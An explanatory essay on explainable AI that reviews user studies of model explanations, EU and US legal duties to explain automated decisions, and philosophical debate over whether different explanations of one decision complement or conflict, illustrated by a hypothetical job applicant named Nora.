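Counterfactuals did less well in a study of house prices. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) divided 236 people into four groups. One group saw no explanations, one saw importance scores, one saw counterfactuals with exact feature values, and one saw counterfactuals with ranges. Afterwards, no group was significantly better than the others at predicting the AI's price for a new house.

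People who saw ranges estimated the true price better than people without explanations, as long as they could also see the AI's price. They also chose more often to let the AI decide, which doesn't necessarily mean they understood it better. Röber and colleagues call ranges superior to the other explanations, but the differences between the kinds of explanation weren't statistically significant.

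People can predict a model's decisions well and still misunderstand how it makes them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI sorted by whether one section contained a peak or a valley. A heat map highlighted that section, but for three of the four groups the researchers had shifted the highlighting partly away from it.

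| Overlap between the heat map and the right section | Correct predictions (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

Even with fully correct maps, only 14 of 51 people could say what the AI was looking for, while 31 described a wrong pattern. Some of those 31 had predicted accurately. Similarly, someone who thought Nora's company rejected people for long career breaks would correctly predict the decisions about Nora, Aron and Mira.

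When explanations don't help, the task may be the reason. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed earlier experiments and found that tasks differ greatly in how much an explanation can improve on what people manage without one. The paper suggests first testing some participants without explanations.

### Judging fairness

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) studied how explanations affect whether people consider a decision just. They invented rejections for loans, promotions and other things, and explained them in four ways: a list of influences, a counterfactual, a similar past case, or statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation. After interviewing 19 people, they ran an online experiment with 325 people, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation or none. The kind of explanation made little difference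 to how just people rated the decisions.

Another 65 people saw all four kinds of explanation for the same applicant, and here the differences were clear. Similar cases did worst and were consistently rated lower than counterfactuals. One interviewee had objected that a past employee's poor performance didn't mean the applicant would do badly too. Nora will probably get only one kind from the company, so the first experiment is closer to her situation.

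An explanation could make an unfair decision seem fair, so a high rating isn't necessarily a good sign. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) therefore included decisions that were unfair by a definite standard. They trained a model on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, and 160 online workers each judged six of its predictions. In two of the six cases, the model trained on the original data would have made the opposite prediction if the defendant's race alone had been different.

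The workers rated these two cases as less fair, and the gap was larger when they saw a counterfactual or similar cases than when they saw an explanation of the whole model. The clearest difference was between counterfactuals and lists of influences. The counterfactual stated outright that a defendant of another race would have got a different prediction. But this lowered ratings only among workers who already thought using race was unfair. A third of the workers thought it was fair or were neutral.

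The test cases also favoured counterfactuals. The model gave race a weight in every prediction, but changing race alone reversed the prediction in only 23 of about 1,000 cases, all close to the threshold. Defendants in the other cases would have got a counterfactual that didn't mention race, whereas the list of influences showed the weight on race to everyone.

### Noticing wrong answers

There is less evidence on whether explanations help people find a model's faults. Bin Rawshan and colleagues cite large experiments by Poursabzi and colleagues in which explanations could make people worse at noticing mistakes. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied the explanations that come with a language model's answers in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 people, in five groups of 25, answers to science and mathematics questions that the participants were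 unlikely to be able to solve. Half the answers were wrong. The last column is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

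The full reasoning and the one-sided argument mainly made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This may be true, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the fall from 53% to 47% could easily be due to chance. The full reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, 60.4%.

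### Finding answers that aren't there

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, investigated what people do when an explanation doesn't contain the answer they want. They trained a neural network on six features from a set of home credit records, and presented its scores as decisions about raising a credit card limit. They then interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an applicant called Alex, using three explanations:

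- **Importance scores**, which were Shapley values for Alex's features.
- **A counterfactual**, which gave the smallest changes that would have produced a better score.
- **Response curves**, which showed how Alex's score would change as one feature varied. They are like partial dependence plots for one person.

For each explanation, the interviewees had to say which features had affected the score most, whether a certain feature had raised or lowered it, whether increasing that feature would help, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. None of the explanations contained the answers to all four questions.

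The interviewees usually understood what an explanation showed. When it didn't answer a question, they usually didn't notice and worked out an answer from their own assumptions. All nine judged the importance of features from the slope or shape of the response curves. Seven thought the features in the counterfactual must be the most important. Four used the importance scores to decide whether Alex should increase or decrease a feature, the inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable.

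Xuan and colleagues next showed the interviewees all three explanations, which together answered every question, but this didn't reliably correct the mistakes. People tended to stick with the explanation they liked best, and when another explanation seemed to agree with the first, some took that as proof that they had read the first one correctly. A chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. One person read the importance scores and still insisted on using the response curves to judge importance. Nobody had told the interviewees why their first explanation couldn't answer the question.

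The researchers then built a chatbot that does this, the Explanation Navigator. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows one that can.

They tested the chatbot online with 316 people, who saw either importance scores or response curves. A third got only the explanation and a short note about it. Another third used a version of the chatbot that stated the explanation's limits but didn't offer a second explanation. The rest used the full chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

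| | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scores: recognised that the answer wasn't there | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves: recognised that the answer wasn't there | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

Stating the limits improved recognition by 21 points for importance scores and 18 points for response curves. Adding the second explanation improved it by another 16 points for importance scores and 26 points for response curves. All four differences were statistically significant.

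On the questions that the explanation could answer, users of the full chatbot did better than people who saw only the explanation. Their accuracy was 80.4% compared with 67.6% for importance scores, and 13.4 points higher for response curves. If they had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on these questions. Chatbot users also spent about six minutes longer on the study, so some of their advantage may come from practice. Practice can't explain much of the difference between the two chatbot groups, which took about the same time.

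No group in the online study received a second explanation without also hearing about the limits of the first, so the evidence that extra explanations alone don't correct people's misunderstandings comes only from the nine interviews. Even with the full chatbot, people missed more than a third of the questions that had no answer.

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, had already listed which questions each kind of explanation can answer. In their table, showing how much each feature mattered in one case answers "Why?", while a counterfactual can also answer "What would have to change?" They wanted to help designers choose explanations, but judging by the interviews, the people who receive the explanations need this information too.

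### The EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a decision that significantly affects them and no human is meaningfully involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

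The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

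If Nora lived in the EU, this right would probably cover her, because the score determines the company's decision. How well each kind of explanation would meet the duty is a matter of interpretation, but the judgment contains some strong hints.

Counterfactuals fit best because they describe how different data would have changed the result. The company could tell Nora that three years of tenure or a test result of 10 would have got her the job. It would be safer to add in plain words that a year of tenure earns two points, a test point earns one, and applicants need 14. The company can easily do this with a transparent model, but an account of a large neural network's internal mechanism might be too complicated to count as an explanation.

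Marginal Shapley values also describe how the formula treated Nora's data, but "−4 for tenure" means little to her unless the company says whom it compared her with. A logical proof that her tenure and test result guaranteed the rejection would be accurate, but it wouldn't show her what the decision would have been with different data.

The words "actually applied" rule out explanations that aren't faithful to the model. The company therefore couldn't cite Nora's career break, or the substitute formula "15 − break", even though that formula gives her the right score. It also doesn't matter whether her break shortened her tenure, because the duty concerns what the company did with her data.

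Aron's case wouldn't show Nora how the company reached its decision, and it could reveal his personal data. Tracing her score to B's record has the same privacy problem, and it explains where the formula came from rather than how the company applied it. It is less clear whether the "principles" include design choices, such as predicting managers' ratings. There is a good argument that they do, because someone who doesn't know what a score predicts can hardly understand or contest it.

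France has a more specific rule for decisions by public bodies. On request, they must disclose the data they used and its source, the parameters and, where appropriate, the weights they applied to the person's case. They could read most of this directly from a transparent model, but could not get it from a counterfactual alone.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and in assessing people's credit. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a person makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already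 provide a right to an explanation, so it should matter most for decisions that aren't fully automated.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a postponement could delay the right in practice, even if the article's own date stays the same. Anyone who wants to rely on it should check the current text of the Act.

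Analyzing the model can't explain the system's role in the decision, because attributions, counterfactuals and circuits would be the same whether the company automatically rejected everyone below 14 or gave their files to a recruiter. Nora would need to know how the company set up its procedure, which is a design explanation in a broad sense.

The company could explain the main elements of the decision with a counterfactual, a faithful attribution or a plain description of the formula. It could produce the first two by running the program, even if a vendor had built it, but it would have to get facts about the target or the training records from the vendor. If a recruiter had made the final decision, the explanation would also have to cover the recruiter's reasons, which can't be found by running the program.

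### Adverse-action notices in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires US lenders that turn down an application to give the applicant specific reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors that the scoring system used, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it normally gives no more than four reasons.

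If a lender used the formula from Nora's case, "length of employment" could be a sufficient reason, but "career break" couldn't.

Attributions fit this duty best. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, each with its own baseline. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. As with integrated gradients, the choice of baseline can change the answer, and a notice based on either one would follow the commentary. Compared with the average applicant, Nora falls short on tenure. But if most people who only just passed had two years of tenure and a test result of 10, she would fall short of them on the test instead.

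Counterfactuals also identify factors, but Nora's two counterfactuals, one for tenure and one for the test, don't show which factor was the principal reason. The logical explanation includes both factors but doesn't rank them. The formula helps the lender find the reasons, but a copy of it isn't a statement of reasons. Similar cases, influential training records and the choice of target aren't factors in the applicant's score, so they couldn't serve as reasons.

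Regulation B applies to credit, so it wouldn't help Nora with a job application. If a US employer rejects someone because of a background report from an outside agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant see the report and dispute mistakes in it. The Act doesn't require the employer to explain how it weighed the report's contents.

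## Whether the explanations complete or contradict each other

Nora now has many answers about a single rejection, each to a different question.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How do applicants with a break like hers score? | 12 points on average, compared with 14 for all applicants |
| How does her gap of two points to the average applicant divide? | −4 for tenure, +2 for the test |
| What would have got her the job? | A third year of tenure, or a test result of 10 |
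| Would she have got it with a one-year break? | Yes, if breaks shorten tenure; no, if caring for relatives causes both |
| How did the company treat similar applicants? | It hired Aron and rejected Mira |
| Which facts guarantee the rejection? | Two years of tenure and a test result of 8, together |
| What if the company had left out B's record? | She would have scored 18 and got the job |
| Why does the company use this formula? | No other weighted sum has a smaller squared error on its four records |

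Kasirzadeh holds that explanations like these complement one another, so nobody has to decide which one is correct. This view seems to rest on four premises:

1. An explanation answers a why-question.
2. One decision raises several why-questions.
3. Different kinds of explanation answer different questions.
4. True answers to different questions cannot conflict.

Kasirzadeh also requires an explanation to be true, whether empirically or mathematically, so a false one isn't a counterexample.

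Not every explanation answers a why-question. An applicant may ask what to do before applying again without caring why the company rejected her. The argument works just as well if explanations can answer other questions too.

One decision can raise several questions. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, add that the same words can express different questions. They describe a user's uncertainty by the input, the output and the gap in the user's understanding, which includes why the user wants to know. Two people who ask "Why did you reject me?" may need different explanations if one wants to reapply and the other wants to learn how the model works in general.

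The claim that different kinds of explanation answer different questions is more doubtful. Kasirzadeh says that a decision raises several why-questions, but also that a single why-question can have several answers. If two methods answer the same question, their answers might conflict.

### Whether all the questions are causal

Karimi argues that every question in explainable AI is causal, and the paper lists six. The first two are what explains the data's distribution and what factors generate the data. The next two are how the model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are why the model made a decision and why that decision would have been different for another input.

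Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches the prediction of the true causal model, and proves two theorems. The sufficiency theorem is that anyone with the true model can answer all six questions. It assumes that there are no causal cycles or unmeasured common causes, and that the background terms are well defined. The proof is short because a causal model determines the distribution of the data, the effects of interventions and the counterfactuals.

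The necessity theorem states that a model with even one wrong equation, or the wrong distribution of background terms, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. This assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two causal models.

The necessity theorem follows almost immediately from that assumption, because a wrong model must differ from the true one on some question, and the true model's answer is right by definition. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier in prediction theory, which researchers rarely have but try to approximate. This is a reasonable way to set a goal, but it won't convince anyone who doubts that explanations have to be causal, because the definition already assumes that they do.

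The theorem also implies only that a wrong model fails on at least one question, not on all of them. The two causal models of Nora's break give different answers about whether a shorter break would have got her the job, but in both, entering a third year of tenure gives 14 points. The company can therefore tell her about the third year without knowing which model is right.

Karimi could reply that the company's formula is itself a causal model of the program, and that entering a different number is an intervention. That seems right, but "causal" then covers both what the program would decide if someone entered a different number and what it would decide if that person had lived a different life. These questions have different answers, so different kinds of explanation can answer different questions even if all of them are causal. The thesis even supports the view that the explanations complement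 each other, since answers computed from a single consistent model can't contradict one another.

Karimi concedes that associations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. An auditor who wants to know whether people with career breaks get lower scores can compare the average scores, 12 and 14, but would need more than that comparison to decide what to change.

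### Whether design questions are causal too

None of Karimi's six questions covers why the company chose to predict managers' ratings or minimise squared error. Other choices could have produced a different formula, so one could add the target, the records and the error measure to the causal model as variables. The training program would be the equation that turns them into a formula.

It is harder to include the mathematical question of why no other weighted sum has a smaller squared error on these records, because there is no event to intervene on. One solution, like Buijsman's, keeps the what-if questions but doesn't require them to be causal. *The Prospects for a Monist Theory of Non-causal Explanation* considers this the most promising way to cover causal and non-causal explanations with one theory. It starts from the philosopher James Woodward's idea that an explanation should show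 how the result would have changed if the factors cited had been different. For example, with other ratings, a different formula would have had the smallest error.

The main doubt raised in the paper is whether such a theory can explain results in pure mathematics. Nora doesn't need it to, because her questions are all about things that could have been different. A theory of what-if questions therefore covers her table better than a strictly causal one.

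Vlases and Morrison's definition of an explanation technique has a similar gap. They define it as a function that takes an input and a model, which leaves out explanations that also need the training records or the company's reasons for choosing a target.

### The disagreement problem

Even methods that seem to address the same question often give different results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. To compare results, they mostly looked at which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Only one thought the numbers were comparable between methods.

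Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement on four data sets. They compared six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP, plain gradients and integrated gradients, in all 15 pairings. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

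For images, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the features. LIME and SHAP scored whole segments of a picture, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image) scored single pixels, and their scores had a correlation of 0.001.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people with experience of machine learning pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

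Two methods can explain the same decision differently and both be correct. For the company's formula, Nora's gradient ranks tenure first, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros ranks the test first. The rankings differ because the methods make different comparisons, even though nothing is approximated. Approximation may also be part of the problem. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complicated models are harder to approximate, so different methods may produce different false explanations.

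In the experiments, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity to small changes, while the second measures contributions relative to a baseline. When two methods make nearly the same calculation, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

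*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) traces such differences to philosophical assumptions. It classes plain gradients as "logical positivist", because the method treats the explanation as something that exists and can be calculated, and integrated gradients as "postmodern", because that method explains an input only relative to a reference point. The labels seem strained, but the methods do differ in this way. Mattioli and colleagues conclude that comparing methods with different assumptions may be meaningless. That goes too far, since one can still compare what the methods imply about the model's output for a particular change in the input.

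### What a disagreement can reveal

Sarpong and Commey propose a principle for interpreting disagreements. A disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about the model only to the extent that they treat missing features alike, use the same baseline and path, and alter cases in the same way. Otherwise it reflects the analyst's choices. They recommend checking four things in order:

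1. Do both methods explain the same output, using features of the same size?
2. Do they treat missing features alike and use the same baseline?
3. How large is each method's approximation error, compared with a longer and more accurate run?
4. If none of this accounts for the difference, report it as a real disagreement.

The steps are sensible, but the principle is too strict. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two methods differ only in how they divide up interactions between features, the gap between their results is a weighted sum of the model's interactions. Someone who knows what each method computes can therefore learn something about the model from the gap.

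They illustrate this with an invented model:

output = 3 × x₁ × x₂ + x₃ + 2 × x₄

The second input, x₂, is 1 or −1, equally often. A method that evaluates x₁ alone assigns it an effect of zero, because the positive and negative effects cancel out. A method that evaluates x₁ with all the other inputs known assigns it 3 × x₁ × x₂. Among cases where x₂ is 1, both methods assign it 3 × x₁. Correlation is the other source of disagreement. Because x₄ tends to be high when x₃ is high, marginal and conditional methods disagree about x₄ until the cases are split by x₃. GRANITE searches for groups of cases within which the methods agree.

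For Nora, too, marginal and conditional Shapley values give different values for her break when she is compared with all applicants, but they match when she is compared only with people who took a three-year break. Both then give −2 for tenure, +2 for the test and 0 for the break. These add up to zero because people with three-year breaks average 12 points, the same as Nora's score. The results match because the question has changed, and they no longer explain why she scored less than 14.

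Another approach is to train the model so that explanation methods agree more. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this that lets developers adjust how much the methods disagree. This may spare developers some confusion, but two methods can agree even if neither provides the information the applicant wants.

Explanations can differ because of error as well as because they answer different questions. The same method, run twice to answer the same question, can give different results. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives the example of running approximate SHAP twice with different random seeds and getting two different sets of important features. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case typically varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeated runs as SHAP's did.

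It often isn't clear how much of a disagreement between explanations is error. In Sarpong and Commey's credit risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently. The feature that LIME ranked first, owning a home, ranked eleventh for SHAP. Someone would have to go through the study's steps to find out why.

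### Tests of faithfulness can disagree too

One might hope to settle a disagreement by testing which explanation is more faithful to the model. However, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They compare three:

- **Infidelity** measures how badly the attributions predict the change in output when someone alters the input.
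- **Sufficiency** measures how much the output falls if only the features named in the explanation remain.
- **Comprehensiveness** measures how much it falls if someone removes those features.

Suppose an applicant has eight years of tenure and a test result of 14, and the explanation for the job offer is "eight years of tenure". With a test result of zero, the applicant would still score 16 and get the job. The tenure was therefore enough for the offer, and the explanation does as well as possible on sufficiency. But the applicant would also get the job with no tenure, scoring 14, so the tenure was not necessary and the explanation does as badly as possible on comprehensiveness.

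Shanklin and colleagues distinguish this kind of disagreement from measurement error and from a dispute about what "faithful" means. People who agree that a faithful explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour must still decide which aspect of that behaviour it should represent. Shanklin and colleagues think the setting can justify some of these choices. They examined a bank's proposed method of selecting reasons for the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants, and found that the purpose and form of the notice supported some of the choices in the method but left others open.

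### When two explanations conflict

The remaining premise, that true answers to different questions cannot conflict, is correct as a point of logic, because two true statements can't contradict each other. But Gijsbers (2016), in *Explanatory Pluralism and the (Dis)Unity of Science*, argues that true explanations of the same fact can still be incompatible in another way. A psychiatric illness, for example, might have a genetic explanation and a sociological one that are logically consistent but have different implications for what would have happened in other circumstances. Gijsbers calls this counterfactual incompatibility and argues that scientists can't combine such explanations into one.

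Nora's break seems to be a case of this. An explanation of the program keeps her tenure at two years, so it implies that she would still have scored 12 if her break had been shorter. An explanation of her life lets her tenure change with the break, so if breaks shorten tenure, it implies that she would have scored 14. The two explanations are compatible once they state what they assume about tenure, and a causal model that includes the program can produce both.

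This suggests a test. Two explanations conflict if they

- concern the same event,
- compare it with the same alternative,
- hold the same things fixed, and
- make different predictions about what some change would do.

| Pair of claims | What differs | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure matters most (gradient); the test matters most (integrated gradients from zero) | The alternative: a slightly different application, or one with zeros | No |
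| The break accounts for 0 points (marginal Shapley value) or −1 (conditional) | Whether the other features keep their usual relationship to the break | No |
| With a one-year break, Nora would have got the job; she would not have | Only the prediction | Yes |
| The program computes 2 × tenure + test; it computes 15 − break | Only the prediction | Yes |

The test can identify a conflict without settling it. Changing only the break on Nora's application is enough to decide between the two formulas, because the program's score stays the same. Nobody can settle the dispute about her life this way, because the company's records fit both causal models.

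The test also requires explanations to be specific. "Tenure was the most important factor" implies no prediction until someone specifies the comparison and what else may change. Many of the disagreements in the interviews by Krishna and colleagues were about such claims. One data scientist, for example, often checked whether salary was more important than credit score.

### True explanations that don't add up

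Even explanations that don't conflict may be hard to combine, because each can hold fixed what the other changes. A third year of tenure would raise Nora's score by two points, and leaving out B's record would raise it by six. Both together would raise it by only six points, rather than eight, because without B's record the formula gives her 18 points regardless of her tenure.

Gijsbers cites Marchionni, who calls two explanations weakly complementary if both are legitimate but can't be combined, and strongly complementary if together they explain more than they do separately. The four premises support only weak complementarity. Strong complementarity between the explanations from tenure and B's record requires retraining the formula and then changing the tenure. This is easy with four records but may be too expensive for a large model.

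### Explanations and points of intervention

In *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, Yao (2021) accepts much of Karimi's starting point and defends a pluralist view of explanation. Yao regards causes as things one can manipulate to bring about a change, and distinguishes four types of explanation that differ in where someone could intervene.

| Type | What it is for | Where to intervene | Example for Nora |
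|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Finding what in the model led to one output | The trained model | Her short tenure cost her four points compared with the average applicant |
| Expectation | Knowing how the model behaves in general | The model's architecture | A year of tenure always adds two points |
| Explication | Helping a person understand | The presentation | The same facts in words she can follow |
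| Role | Justifying the use of the model | The people and rules around it | Why a score decides, and not a recruiter |

Yao holds that none of these types can replace another, although some depend on others. For example, an explanation that is easy to understand still needs an accurate diagnosis. Yao compares this with investigating a plane crash. The flight recorder may show what went wrong on board, but investigators also look at the pilots, the maintenance crews and the regulations, and recommend how to prevent another crash.

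This is a helpful way to choose an explanation because it starts with what someone wants to change, but the categories are not clearly separated. Explication concerns how well a person understands an explanation, so it applies to all the other types. Yao also lists LIME and Shapley values as methods that identify mechanisms in a model, but both can work from inputs and outputs alone. The two small networks that compute Nora's score by different steps would get identical Shapley values.

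### Choosing explanations that go together

If no single explanation is enough, a company has to decide which ones to combine. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose choosing a second explanation that corrects what people are likely to misread in the first. It should add something new, and may be more general or more detailed than the first. It should also avoid repetition, but have enough in common with the first for people to connect the two. They express the balance as

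information gain = information in the second explanation − information it shares with the first

A high gain isn't always best, because two explanations with nothing in common have the highest gain but are hard to connect.

Xuan and colleagues recommend pairing a counterfactual with an attribution for the same case, since each can correct a misreading of the other. In their example, cholesterol contributes most to a patient's predicted risk of a heart attack, but in the counterfactual the patient has lower blood pressure and exercises more.

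They consider it redundant to give both decision rules and counterfactuals, since both show which feature values lead to which outcome. That is true for anyone who can work out one from the other. With the company's formula and the threshold of 14, Nora can calculate both of her counterfactuals. But if the rules only approximate a complicated model, a counterfactual checked on the model itself confirms that the change would alter the model's decision, which the rules can't guarantee.

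Their example of an incoherent pair is a counterfactual with global feature importance, because one is about a single case and the other about the whole model. Yet they also recommend combining the overall importance of features in house prices with their importance for one house. The house pair may be easier to follow because both parts measure importance, so people only have to get used to one change at a time. Nora would have more trouble connecting the permutation importance of 64 for tenure and 16 for the test with the advice that two more test points would be enough.

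The framework gives no precise way to measure information, beyond suggestions such as counting features or new concepts, and it doesn't check whether the explanations are true. For example, the false formula "15 − break" would count as adding a lot of new information to Nora's counterfactuals. A company should therefore test explanations for faithfulness and conflicts before it pairs them. The 2025 paper leaves user studies for future work, and in the interviews for *Explanation Navigator*, extra explanations didn't reliably correct people's mistakes.

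### How an easy explanation can hide the main reason

Kasirzadeh warns that if researchers aim only for explanations that lay people can understand, companies may be able to hide the main reason for a decision. The company could tell Nora that one more year of tenure would have got her the job. This is true and useful, and she might not ask anything else. She then wouldn't learn that tenure counts only because of B's record, or that a formula giving tenure and test points equal weight would have got her the job.

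A company that chooses which explanation to give also chooses which question to answer, and it can choose the least embarrassing one. Its answers can all be true and consistent, so checking for errors and contradictions won't reveal the omission. This is a worry even if there is no single main reason for a decision. It would be odd for a pluralist to claim there is one, since for a pluralist the reason depends on the question. The main reason Nora scored less than the average applicant is her short tenure, and the main reason tenure counts is B's record.

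Kasirzadeh's remedy is a "maximalist" explanation, which covers the representation, the statistics and the optimisation as well as the data, even if lay people can't follow all of it. Kasirzadeh wants this only for important decisions and considers it unnecessary for a program that recognises cats. For hiring, it seems reasonable to give the full explanation to someone who can check it, such as an auditor, and a shorter one to the applicant.

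Vlases and Morrison would let users ask questions in their own words and have a language model choose the explanation technique. Users, rather than the company, would then choose the questions, at least if the company doesn't control how the language model interprets them. Vlases and Morrison describe this design but don't test whether it helps. It also can't help with questions people don't know they could ask. Nora is unlikely to ask why the formula predicts managers' ratings unless someone has told her that it does, so the company would have to disclose the target, the source of the records and the error measure without being asked.
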